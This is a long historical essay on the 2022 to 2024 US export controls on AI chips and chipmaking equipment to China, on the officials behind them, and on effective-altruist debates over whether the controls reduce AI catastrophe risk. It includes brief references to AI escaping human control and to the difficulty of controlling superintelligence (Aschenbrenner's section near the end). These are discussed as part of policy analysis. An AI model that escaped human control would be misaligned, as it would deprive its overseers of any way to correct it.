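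On its own, this might have helped Chinese chip designers. Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to an estimate in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, and its departure would leave them many customers. Critics raised this objection in September 2022, when they knew only that the government had stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their best chips to China. The rest of the rule was meant to address that objection.

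Chinese designers depend on specialised software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip, and three companies headquartered in the United States dominate the market for it. But a designer may already own a copy, or pirate one, so the rule restricted factories instead. It barred any factory that uses American equipment, as all advanced factories do, from making high-end AI or supercomputer chips for Chinese designers without a licence. For 28 Chinese organisations that had supported military supercomputing, the restriction covered all chips.

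Chinese factories could still make chips for Chinese designers, so the rule also restricted chipmaking machines. For processors, the limits began at 16 or 14 nanometres, the point at which transistors become three-dimensional. For DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, they began at 18 nanometres, and for NAND, its long-term storage, at 128 layers. SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Americans also needed a licence to maintain or upgrade machines in Chinese factories working at these levels. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, expected this licence requirement to do disproportionate damage, because the machines are finicky and it affected production lines that were already running.

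China could still try to build its own chipmaking equipment, so the rule also restricted exports of American components, software and know-how for making it, however old the design. Rasser and Wolf noted that companies could still ship foreign-made components to China from outside the United States. Even so, CSIS considered American components the most durable of the American advantages, because without them a Chinese equipment industry would have to repeat seven decades of work.

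### The official reasons

The Bureau gave military and human rights reasons for the rule and did not cite the danger of AI escaping human control. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, in the American Journal of International Law, quotes its reasons. The Bureau said advanced computing could help China design nuclear and other weapons, plan military operations faster, improve its autonomous systems and track its own citizens.

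These reasons do not explain why a Chinese online retailer should be barred from buying an A100. Officials justified that by pointing to military-civil fusion and to the Obama administration's 2015 ban on selling Intel's best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. According to CSIS, shell companies kept buying the processors, and China's National University of Defense Technology built new supercomputers with them.

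Matheny had drawn a different lesson from the Intel case, that controls push China to design its own chips. A ban on sales to everyone makes sense as a response to smuggling through civilian companies, but it leads to more substitution unless China also lacks the machines to produce substitutes. The administration tried to deal with both problems by restricting chips and machines together.

Rasser and Wolf point out that the rule dealt with ordinary commercial products and added nothing on goods designed for weapons, which the United States had long refused to sell to China. Officials had decided that China's ability to make advanced chips was itself a security risk, whatever a particular chip was for.

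### As large a lead as possible

Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the goal behind it. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. Sullivan said this approach was out of date and that, in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..." (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

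The change makes more sense for AI than for most technologies, because many older chips can together do the work of fewer new ones. If each generation does two and a half times the work of the one before, a Chinese laboratory limited to chips two generations old could match an American one by buying about six times as many and paying for the extra electricity. A Carnegie Endowment study (2026), based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, reports that this was the administration's reasoning, and that most people assumed China would get around the limits of cost and energy. A sliding scale would also let China buy an A100 once American chips had moved far enough ahead, whereas a fixed performance threshold continues to bar the sale, so each new American chip widens the gap between what the United States has and what China may buy.

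Sullivan's goal was much more ambitious than the National Security Commission's minimum lead of two generations. CSIS thought the government was now trying to push China's chip industry below its current level. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy on the National Security Council, defended the new goal in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He said that the West had never meant to leave the Soviet Union just two generations behind, and that this idea caught on only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable enemy.

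Sullivan also described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said the two descriptions were consistent because the administration sought the largest possible lead only in the technologies inside the yard. His colleagues were less sure which technologies those were, and one former senior official complained to Carnegie that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people".

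### Allies and revisions

The United States imposed its controls before its allies had agreed to follow. Rasser and Wolf warned that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could produce substitutes for some of the restricted American machines within months. The Dutch government apparently saw tools for making commercial chips as too indirect a threat, and the Japanese had no incentive to act before the Dutch. American officials hoped to show they were serious by hurting their own companies first. Both governments agreed to join in January 2023, according to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025. They later tightened their controls, though by less than Washington wanted.

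Nvidia adapted faster than the allies did. It designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with links to other chips that were too slow to meet the second of the rule's two conditions, so the rule did not cover them. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau dropped that condition and adopted the measures of total performance and performance density that it still uses. The revised rule covered both chips, some high-end gaming chips, and the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused.

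In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI chips from sitting idle. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking machines from anywhere in the world, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. A worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips followed in January 2025, days before Biden left office.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the chip controls with CoCom, through which Western allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc. It argues that such regimes expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. The Biden controls did expand, but Ben Buchanan, who worked on them in the White House, draws the opposite conclusion in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He wishes the government had used the 2023 formula from the start and restricted memory sooner, which would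 have left less to add later.

### The case that effective altruists were behind it

Jacob Davis, an early and prominent accuser, argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that longtermists had been "key players" in Biden's decision (*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, 2023). Longtermism, an outlook common among effective altruists, gives great moral weight to the far future and therefore to preventing human extinction. In February 2024, Davis went further, writing in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* that the rule "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

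Davis relied on public documents, and the careers are easy to confirm. The table adds Chris McGuire, who was as closely involved in the policy as anyone but had never worked at CSET.

| | Before 2021 | In the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| **Jason Matheny** | Bostrom's institute at Oxford; head of the intelligence services' research agency; first director of CSET | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, until mid-2022 |
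| **Tarun Chhabra** | Foreign-policy think tanks; CSET | Senior director for technology and national security, National Security Council |
| **Saif Khan** | Chip specialist at CSET | Director for technology and national security, National Security Council |
| **Ben Buchanan** | Scholar of cyber operations; CSET | Several White House posts, later special adviser on AI |
| **Chris McGuire** | State Department official working on nuclear arms control; research director at the National Security Commission | White House science office, then deputy to Chhabra |

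Matheny and Khan had also publicly lobbied for something like the rule. Matheny urged a House committee in September 2020 to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, and Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021, just before joining the National Security Council. Open Philanthropy, funded largely by a donor committed to effective altruism, had paid for most of CSET's early work. Chhabra later became head of national security policy at Anthropic, which has many ties to the movement, but his taking that job in 2025 is poor evidence of what he believed in 2021.

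The argument is weakest where it treats a tie to CSET as a tie to effective altruism. That inference is easiest to defend for Matheny, who had called existential risk a neglected subject. For Chhabra and Buchanan, the evidence is mainly that CSET employed them. Davis also counted Kevin Wolf, who co-wrote the article with Rasser. Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, before CSET existed, and became a CSET fellow only in February 2022. A well-funded think tank on a subject that few others studied was bound to attract people who cared about the subject and had no interest in the donor's philosophy.

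The rule also only partly matches CSET's papers. The two are close on chipmaking machines, but the rule banned the best chips even for the peaceful uses that CSET's early papers had favoured, and it went ahead without the allies those papers had described as essential. Davis thought that the rule's warnings about supercomputers and weapons design could have come from a CSET paper, but the Pentagon might equally have written them.

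The chip ban is the part of the rule most directly about AI, but CSET's early papers support it less than any other part. According to The Wire China, the officials began during the presidential transition with a plan for chipmaking machines and later extended it to AI chips. Buchanan attributes this change in thinking between 2020 and 2022 to the scaling laws. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, showed that a language model's predictions improve in a regular way as its developers increase the compute, the data and the size of the model. GPT-3 appeared a few months later and seemed to confirm this. If more compute reliably produced better AI, selling chips to China would help it build better AI, even if the buyer's aims were peaceful.

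### How the White House reached its decision

Sullivan, who had no background in AI, gave these people their opportunity. He says in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he created the technology directorate at the National Security Council "from whole cloth" and regarded chip controls as his responsibility. Chhabra ran the directorate, which Carnegie describes as a central driver of the policy. He and McGuire led the search for choke points and legal ways to use them. The officials also had informal contacts with the leading AI laboratories. By the summer of 2021 the council's most senior members had approved a strategy paper, and a first plan for the controls was ready late that year.

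The Pentagon and the Departments of State and Energy sided with the National Security Council on the plan, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative wanted a looser policy. They all accepted some controls but disagreed over how far to go. Treasury officials believed that China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more influence in future talks about AI if Chinese companies still relied on its technology. In 2020, Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument for selling chips, though only alongside strict controls on machines. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was also sceptical. She called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" in December 2024, after two years of enforcing the policy and pressing allies to join it.

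Nvidia also fought the controls, in what one official described to Carnegie as a "scorched-earth campaign". This complicates a later version of the Jacobin critique, *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026), which accuses Silicon Valley of using the rivalry with China to escape regulation. That may be true of AI developers and defence contractors, but Nvidia, the richest company in the chip business, spent years arguing that the danger from China was exaggerated.

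Biden sided with the National Security Council and, according to The Wire China, had approved the controls by early 2022. He told officials to keep them narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition generally. Two events that summer settled the timing. Nvidia was preparing for full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island. One official told Carnegie that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

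### Drafting, reasons and timing

Davis conflates three claims: that these people drafted the policy, that they supplied the reasons for it, and that they made it happen sooner.

There is good evidence that former CSET staff led the design of the controls. Buchanan says the small group that pushed for them in 2021 consisted of himself, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and Teddy Collins. The Wire China's sources describe Chhabra as a key architect. These are mostly the recollections of people who benefit from appearing far-sighted, and Carnegie warns of possible "self-aggrandizements". But Carnegie also interviewed Treasury officials who had opposed stricter controls, and its account also gives the technology directorate the leading role.

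This does not show that effective altruists wrote the rule. McGuire came from arms control, the Bureau issued the regulation, and Matheny had left to run RAND three months before it appeared. The legal method came from the first Trump administration. McGuire explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that Trump's officials had used it to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that the Biden team applied it to a whole country for certain types of chip. Sullivan also says Trump's officials "pioneered" choke-point controls when they stopped China from getting ASML's most advanced machines.

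The claim about reasons has the most support, though the public reasons alone would not show it. Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions", meaning the belief that AI will soon equal humans at most tasks. He says that nuclear weapons and codebreaking were reason enough, and that everything the government said about them was true. Chhabra is more candid about how much those reasons mattered. He told ChinaTalk that the development of language models had been a big focus in 2022, but that nuclear modelling was the easiest thing for people to understand. He added that weapons designers did not use enough chips for export controls to really affect them. That point does not apply to military uses of AI itself, which the rule also mentioned. But the government put forward a true reason that was not its main one, because few people in 2022 would have accepted a forecast about language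 models.

That forecast did come from the circle around CSET, the National Security Commission and the AI laboratories. McGuire says some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility. He and those colleagues could all support the controls because they expected the policy to be worthwhile whether or not the laws held. Sullivan also says he was convinced before ChatGPT that compute was central to an advantage in AI.

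But the forecast served a hawkish purpose. The officials Carnegie interviewed wanted the United States to win the race to artificial general intelligence and feared the consequences if China won. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, in 2025 that the original aim was to avoid handing a competitor something it could use against the United States. He said he took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously but found such questions "too imponderable at the moment" and concentrated on more concrete dangers. If Matheny or Khan hoped that the rule would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, they only needed Sullivan to believe that compute determines who leads in AI. Safety advocates and hawks could cooperate on that point without discussing anything else. This looks more like Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreement than frame bridging.

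The group probably also made the chip ban happen sooner. Some further controls were coming anyway. Trump's officials had already restricted Huawei, SMIC and the best lithography machines, the Pentagon was worried about China's armed forces, and Republicans in Congress responded to the October rule by asking for more. But most of that pressure concerned particular companies or chipmaking machines. Even the National Security Commission had not proposed stopping Chinese companies from buying AI chips. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip analyst, told The Wire China that the complete end of AI chip sales was one of the biggest surprises in the rule.

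ChatGPT appeared less than two months later and made AI a subject that every politician needed a view on. Hawks would probably have discovered the importance of AI chips on their own in 2023 or 2024, so a reasonable guess, though nobody can test it, is that the group brought the ban forward by a year or two. The resistance from Commerce and the Treasury shows that former CSET staff could not dictate policy, but it also suggests that a ban this broad needed determined advocates inside the government. Sullivan might have found other advocates. He and Kurt Campbell, later Biden's chief Asia adviser, had written in 2019 that the era of engagement with China was over, and he built the technology directorate because he already expected technology to be central to the rivalry. But few other candidates would have arrived in January 2021 after two years of studying where the chip supply chain could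 be cut.

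## 2022 to 2024: safety advocates argue over whether the controls reduce risk

Most safety advocates had no part in the October 2022 rule and learned of it from the news. On 14 October, a week after the rule appeared, Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), summarised CSIS's analysis of it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* and asked how it would affect the risk of a global catastrophe. Clare was surprised by how strong the rule was and how little anyone had written about its wider effects. Commenters disagreed from the first day.

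### The first replies

Clare asked three groups of questions, beginning with how far the rule would set China back and whether the delay would fall in the years when AI became dangerous. Clare could not say whether the delay would last years or decades, because that depended on whether America's allies joined and how well Beijing responded. In the long run, the controls might even produce a strong Chinese AI industry that needed nothing from the West.

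The second group was about war. Clare found the evidence that trade keeps the peace surprisingly mixed, but thought countries with separate supply chains might have less to lose by fighting. But if the most dangerous moment comes when a rising power overtakes the leading one, the controls might postpone it. The last group was about other shared dangers, such as pandemics and climate change, which a more hostile relationship could make it harder to tackle together.

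In the comment that got the most votes, the computer scientist Wei Dai praised the rule as decisive and well designed, and as a sign that "pockets of competence" survived in the American government. Dai left open whether hurting Chinese AI would make anyone safer.

A user called aogara thought the rule was justified by the ordinary standards of American foreign policy, because trade had not made China less authoritarian or less aggressive. The rule looked worse to aogara as a way to prevent a catastrophe. It would slow Chinese AI by a few years, which would be good if China "more or less does not care" about existential risk, but it would also reduce American influence and raise the chance of war.

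Others were more critical. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, wrote that the rule would push China to work even harder on its AI plan for 2030. A user called Sharmake argued that whether humans could control an AI at all mattered much more than whose values it had. Thomas Kwa objected that whether humans keep control depends partly on how many developers there are, how careful they are and how likely their countries are to fight, and that the rule pushed these factors in different directions.

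Charles He doubted that officials had acted because they believed AI would transform the world. He thought they more likely meant "transformative" in the business sense. Later interviews with Biden's officials suggest he was wrong, since the scaling laws had persuaded several of them.

Fewer than ten people discussed the rule itself under Clare's post, so the thread shows which arguments active members took seriously but is little evidence of how many held each view. In October and November 2022, just as the controls came into force, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* for Open Philanthropy. It went to 229 people with knowledge of the field, and 107 replied. They were asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals in AI governance, and what overall plan they had for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI. The results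 might have shown how common each view was, but Rethink Priorities kept them out of its public post and asked readers of the summary to observe limits on sharing it. Claims about what "most" safety advocates thought of the controls in these years therefore rest mainly on personal impressions.

### What the controls could gain

One argument for the controls is that they reduce the number of developers near the frontier, since a country without advanced chips should have fewer companies able to train a leading model. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founders and now its head, explained in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that two developers can coordinate more easily than ten, and that a regulator has fewer of them to watch. The 2013 race model gives the argument some support, because extra teams can raise the risk of disaster. Toner was still wary of the conclusion, because avoiding an accident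 does not protect everyone else from the few people who control a very powerful technology. She thinks history gives little reason to trust small groups with that much power.

By mid-2024 the number of Chinese developers near the frontier had not obviously fallen. Sihao Huang, who worked on chip policy at RAND, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that four or five Chinese companies were competing to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained in 2022. A year earlier, engineers in Beijing had described combining old and new Nvidia processors with Huawei chips and gaming cards in systems that crashed every few days. Since then, Chinese developers had reached about GPT-4's level using largely imported chips, many of them stockpiled.

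Huang estimated that China was a year and a half to two years behind and thought it was an open question whether its companies could keep up as American firms built far larger data centres. That was a reasonable view, but some people had concluded from the gap that Chinese AI was too far behind to matter. A commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a later post on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers, listed that belief among the community's mistakes.

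A better argument, at least in theory, is that controls can slow a rival without speeding up the leader. A government that fears losing a race could instead subsidise its own developers or relax their rules, but that would leave everyone less time for safety research. Huang believed the controls had already opened a gap, and that Americans could slow down and regulate AI "without worrying that China is behind our shoulders".

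There is little evidence of slowing down. In the same interview, Huang said that the United States still had no comprehensive AI law. He also guessed that an engineer at Google DeepMind worries about Anthropic and OpenAI and hardly thinks about Alibaba. If Western companies hurry because they are competing with each other, a larger lead over China does little to slow them down. Erich Grunewald, who defended the controls in a later exchange on the forum, was more cautious than Huang. He wrote that the controls give the United States slack which "one can hope" it will use for safety.

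The controls may also speed up American progress. When chip factories cannot meet demand, a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in China can go to a buyer in the United States. The controls would then shift computing power from Chinese developers to American ones. China hawks want that shift, but safety advocates would gain from it only if the American developers were more careful.

Some dangers also don't depend on China training its own frontier models. Huang pointed out that Chinese users could download open-weight American models, such as Meta's Llama, and remove their safeguards, and that China could steal the parameters of a closed model. The largest models for designing proteins and other biological molecules needed orders of magnitude less compute than the largest language models. Chip controls work best against dangers that require the most chips, so someone worried about a misaligned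 superintelligence has more reason to support them than someone worried about an engineered virus.

The remaining argument was that dangerous systems should stay with the developers most likely to handle them carefully. In October 2022 aogara pointed out that OpenAI and DeepMind, leading developers that would benefit from the rule, were openly concerned about existential risk and had invested in safety. American politicians also seemed easier to persuade, since two senators had introduced a bill requiring the president to assess catastrophic and existential risks. Aogara knew of no major group in China that claimed to care about existential risk from AI. A user called ofer replied by citing the Beijing AI Principles, which a Beijing research institute had published in 2019. They called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race" and for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence.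 Ofer also asked whether the US government was better able than China's to make companies obey.

Later evidence did not clearly favour either government. According to Huang, China's internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release, long before the United States had anything comparable, but its main concern was censorship. Much of the new Chinese research on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its makers intend, also served censorship. Chinese speakers also discussed superintelligence at the UN and at official meetings in Beijing. Huang looked for signs that the Chinese government would give up some economic growth for safety and had seen none, though other governments and the leading laboratories had shown few either.

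Even if aogara was right about OpenAI and DeepMind in 2022, the controls favoured every American developer, including ones that cared little about safety. They would also keep favouring OpenAI and DeepMind if those companies became less careful.

### What the controls could cost

Critics expected China to build its own chip industry, as Matheny had warned in 2019. Aogara mentioned CodeGeeX, a language model that its developers had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Wei Dai replied that Huawei had designed the chips but TSMC had made them, and that TSMC would no longer be allowed to make them for China. The example showed how much Chinese designers still depended on a foreign manufacturer. In mid-2024 Huang said that China still could not make chips with the newest processes. China could still build a separate industry eventually, so whether the controls reduce risk depends largely on when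 AI becomes dangerous.

Aogara thought that people who expect dangerous AI to take longer to arrive should care more about keeping American influence over Chinese AI. The reasoning was roughly as follows. Suppose the controls hold China back for ten years but leave it with a supply chain that no foreign government can cut. The controls would help if AI became dangerous in the fifth year, but if that happened in the twentieth, the United States would have given up its influence long before needing it.

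In a later post, alesziegler reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if superintelligence is close, the urgent task is an international pause, which requires trust that the controls destroy. The case for controls is somewhat better if superintelligence is a century away, though alesziegler would still reject them. The two disagree because alesziegler thinks China and the United States could agree to pause, while aogara's comparison leaves that possibility out. Grunewald doubts that such an agreement is likely and that easing the controls would do much to bring it about. If both doubts are correct, the controls look good on short timelines, because they help whenever diplomacy fails.

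Aogara feared that Washington would lose leverage if China stopped relying on American chips, because it could no longer threaten to withhold them to secure safety standards. Treasury officials had made a similar point inside the government. Supporters of the controls answer that the restriction is itself leverage. One of them argued in the exchange with alesziegler that a country disarms as part of a treaty, not before it, and that China will accept a pause only if it expects to lose the race.

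Both kinds of leverage exist, but they weaken each other. A threat to stop selling chips works only while sales continue. Once sales have stopped, Washington can offer to resume them, and that offer is worth less each year as Chinese chips improve. Alesziegler also notes that the more the controls succeed, the larger the lead Americans would have to give up in a deal between equals, and the harder it would be to win domestic support for such a deal. Alesziegler suggests this may be why Cold War nuclear arms treaties were not possible until the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

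The most frightening possible consequence of the controls is a war over Taiwan. Aogara wrote that losing Taiwan would probably be better than raising the chance of nuclear war by 0.1%. If that means a tenth of a percentage point, it implies that nuclear war would be at least a thousand times worse than losing Taiwan. Even a slight increase in the risk of war could then outweigh the benefit of delaying Chinese AI by several years.

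The usual argument that the controls make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely is based on TSMC, which makes China's best chips. China has less reason to avoid attacking the island if it is no longer allowed to buy those chips. But the rule covered only high-end chips, and Chinese companies could still order ordinary ones from Taiwan. Losing the best chips probably made only a small difference to a decision that also involves sovereignty, military risk and the rest of China's foreign trade.

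War could also start because the American lead grew large enough to frighten Beijing. Huang asked 80,000 Hours to imagine the United States, around 2040, about to deploy AI that could speed up its own development. A Chinese leader who expected permanent American dominance might consider a nuclear attack to prevent it. Huang supported the controls but wanted them combined with talks, verification and a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, so that losing the race would seem bearable. In the race model, these measures would lower the enmity between the teams while the controls increased the lead. People who favour the controls without such measures need to explain why a growing lead would not provoke China.

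Miller's objection, that Beijing would learn from the rule that AI would decide national power, is less well supported than the others. China had planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI. Three years after the rule, Toner told Wiblin she saw little evidence that Chinese leaders shared Silicon Valley's belief that artificial general intelligence was imminent, although a few companies such as DeepSeek did. Huang had found engineers in Shenzhen anxious to catch up, but also many laboratories that saw themselves as makers of consumer products. The rule could still have strengthened Beijing's wish to make its own chips without convincing it that superintelligence was near.

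### The charge of promoting a new cold war

In 2023 Mohammad Ismam Huda posted a link on the EA Forum to a Jacobin article that accused longtermists of pushing a new cold war with China. Huda thought the article raised a real dilemma for effective altruists, who want both to make AI safe and to prevent a great-power war. The post drew 16 comments, compared with 19 for Clare's, according to the forum's *Export controls* page.

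The most detailed reply disputed the Jacobin article's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains and upset world markets. The commenter answered that China made perhaps a tenth of the world's chips, that most factories were running well below capacity, and that Samsung's profits had fallen because the memory chip market is cyclical. The commenter added that the article seemed to blame the controls for both a shortage and a glut of chips. In response to the claim that the controls had failed, the commenter acknowledged that Nvidia had designed weaker chips for China but said the gap between those and its best products would grow.

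After these corrections, the same commenter accepted much of the charge, agreeing that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and that the rise in tension between China and the West was "fairly concerning". The commenter added that whether CSET's contribution had been a good idea probably depended on one's views about existential risk from AI. This was a fair description of the disagreement, and the thread could have gone on to discuss how much extra tension a given reduction in AI risk would justify.

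Much of the discussion was about whether Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the National Security Commission, counted as a longtermist. Some commenters said that he was worried about existential risk and had financed projects in the movement. Others answered that many people worry about AI without being longtermists, and that he had done a lot to speed up its development. One participant thought the label was a distraction, and argued that if people influenced by longtermist ideas keep founding companies that join the AI race, then the ideas tend to do harm in practice, whatever the founders call themselves. Nobody had numbers on how the controls affected risk, which made that harder to argue about than the question of responsibility.

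Some criticism was about tone. In August 2023 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, reported on China's efforts to keep its access to chips through smuggling, purchases just under the legal limit and domestic investment. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a forum post built around a letter of complaint to the Center, objected that such coverage encouraged readers to think in terms of conflict. It accepted that the facts reported could be true, but argued that they could still mislead through emphasis. It also held that the two blocs could cooperate, and that neither would win if one of them destroyed everyone.

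### Hawkishness or restraint

The argument sharpened in November 2024, after a congressional commission recommended a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence before China. Larks (2024) posted the news on the forum in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, and one reader replied, "we contributed to this". Others denied responsibility, since most of the movement opposed an arms race.

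Karthik Tadepalli, another commenter, asked how they could oppose an arms race and support the controls. He argued that the controls alone were enough to start one, because they were a declaration of hostility and forced the two economies apart, so each side had less to lose and more to gain from racing. He said anyone who wanted to prevent an arms race "couldn't pick a worse policy", so its supporters must find an arms race acceptable.

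The last step does not follow, because a person might back the controls if a race seems to be under way already, or if slowing one side seems better than encouraging the other. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Tadepalli's claim was too strong, but he had considered the work on controls harmful from the start. When effective altruists celebrated the controls as a great success, he became more inclined to think that their future work on AI policy would do more harm than good, though he was influenced more by the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded many of the movement's projects.

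In a second forum discussion that month, participants discussed CSET. Habryka had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but he warned that this was a rumour and gave it even odds of being true. But another participant wrote that CSET under Matheny was known for opposing escalation and had spent its early years showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, partly because false fears were feeding an arms race. Some of the same people had supported export controls, whose effect on the race was harder to judge.

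A critic replied that the controls were "a pretty central example of hawkishness towards China", arguing that everything written in their favour was about beating China in AI. CSET's defender answered that some supporters had liked the controls because they set China back without necessarily bringing the United States closer to artificial general intelligence. These supporters did want American dominance, the defender said, but not through heavy investment in American AI.

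Both descriptions fit part of the record. The proposals in CSET's early papers would have let China keep buying AI chips for peaceful uses, but the papers also argued that democracies had to stay ahead. A supporter who cared only about slowing AI would have agreed with little of the official case for the rule.

One participant then said that pushing for an arms race is wrong even if there is only a 5% chance that alignment is hard. Another replied that many supporters of racing think a Chinese AI that obeys its makers would be about as bad as one that escapes control. Let *p* be the extra chance of catastrophe from racing, *q* the reduction in the chance that China gets a powerful and obedient AI first, and *v* how bad that outcome is as a fraction of a catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile only if *qv* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%, *v* must be more than a quarter.

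For a hawk, *v* may be close to 1, which corresponds to complete enmity in the 2013 model. A commenter in the thread called this view unreasonable because China's values presumably include humans existing and mostly having good lives. Chip controls without an American crash programme might have a smaller *p*, so a safety advocate could support them at a lower value of *v*. Tadepalli would not accept that, because he thought the controls would cause the race anyway.

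The participants disagreed about what their community had believed. One recalled that the need to beat China was the mainstream position just before ChatGPT appeared, and cited an Astral Codex Ten essay that asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Another remembered no such consensus, but mostly knew people who expected catastrophe no matter who built the AI. The essay reported that when AI policy specialists were told how hard an agreement with China would be, they asked whether it was harder than alignment.

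Habryka's best explanation was that being in Washington had changed people's minds. He suggested that few people there would listen to someone who said that AI would be very powerful and that there was no hurry to beat China, so people working on policy drifted towards the hawks. He was unsure of this, and was guessing at other people's motives from outside. Toner described similar pressure from inside. She told Wiblin that "China bad" had been one of the few things people in American politics could agree on, so policies that hurt China could win support before anyone had settled what they were for or how to tell whether they had worked.

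## 2024: the controls become part of a plan to lead

Until 2024, most safety advocates who supported the chip controls valued them as a way to slow one developer down. That year, two widely read essays gave the controls a larger purpose. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the United States had to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) before China did. In October, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI and then offer its rivals terms.

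Both men came from AI safety. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than its makers. Amodei, who now ran Anthropic, had warned in 2017 that a race with China would invite a safety disaster. Aschenbrenner's confidence was more unusual than his views. Fortune (2025), which spoke to more than a dozen people who knew him or worked in the industry, reports that he took ideas already gaining ground in the AI laboratories and turned them into a coherent story. He later started an investment fund based on those ideas.

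### The entente strategy

Most of Amodei's essay is about the good AI could do, for example in medicine. The strategy takes up a few paragraphs on peace and government. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would also give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, and offers an "entente strategy" as his current best guess at how to get it. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, which Jason Matheny ran by then.

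In Amodei's plan, the coalition first gets ahead by securing its own supply of chips, building larger AI systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. He thinks even a temporary advantage might be enough. The coalition then uses its AI to gain military superiority, which he calls the stick. As the carrot, it offers more and more countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As other countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. He hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

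The controls belong to the first step, and a China hawk could accept nearly all of the rest. Amodei's account of the entente does not mention AI escaping human control or a pause for safety, so it explains why democracies should lead but not why their lead would make AI safer. His company, Anthropic, made that connection in 2026, when it hoped that democracies would secure a "commanding lead by 2028", partly to avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race.

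Some people who had worked on chip policy for years also supported the idea. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most advanced AI. Its other co-authors, Matheny and Eric Schmidt, had both served on the National Security Commission.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner explained how a lead could make AI safer. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his forecast that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027. It would then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence followed about a year later. Whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

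Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition was not much larger than the Iraqi army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because AI would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He doubts that even nuclear weapons would protect the side that was behind, since swarms of tiny drones might find and disable its missiles.

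He also expects serious trouble controlling such systems. At the most dangerous moment, developers might have to stop for six months, or move much of their computing power from improving AI to making it safe. He argues that a country two months ahead of its rival would not have time for this, but a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead.

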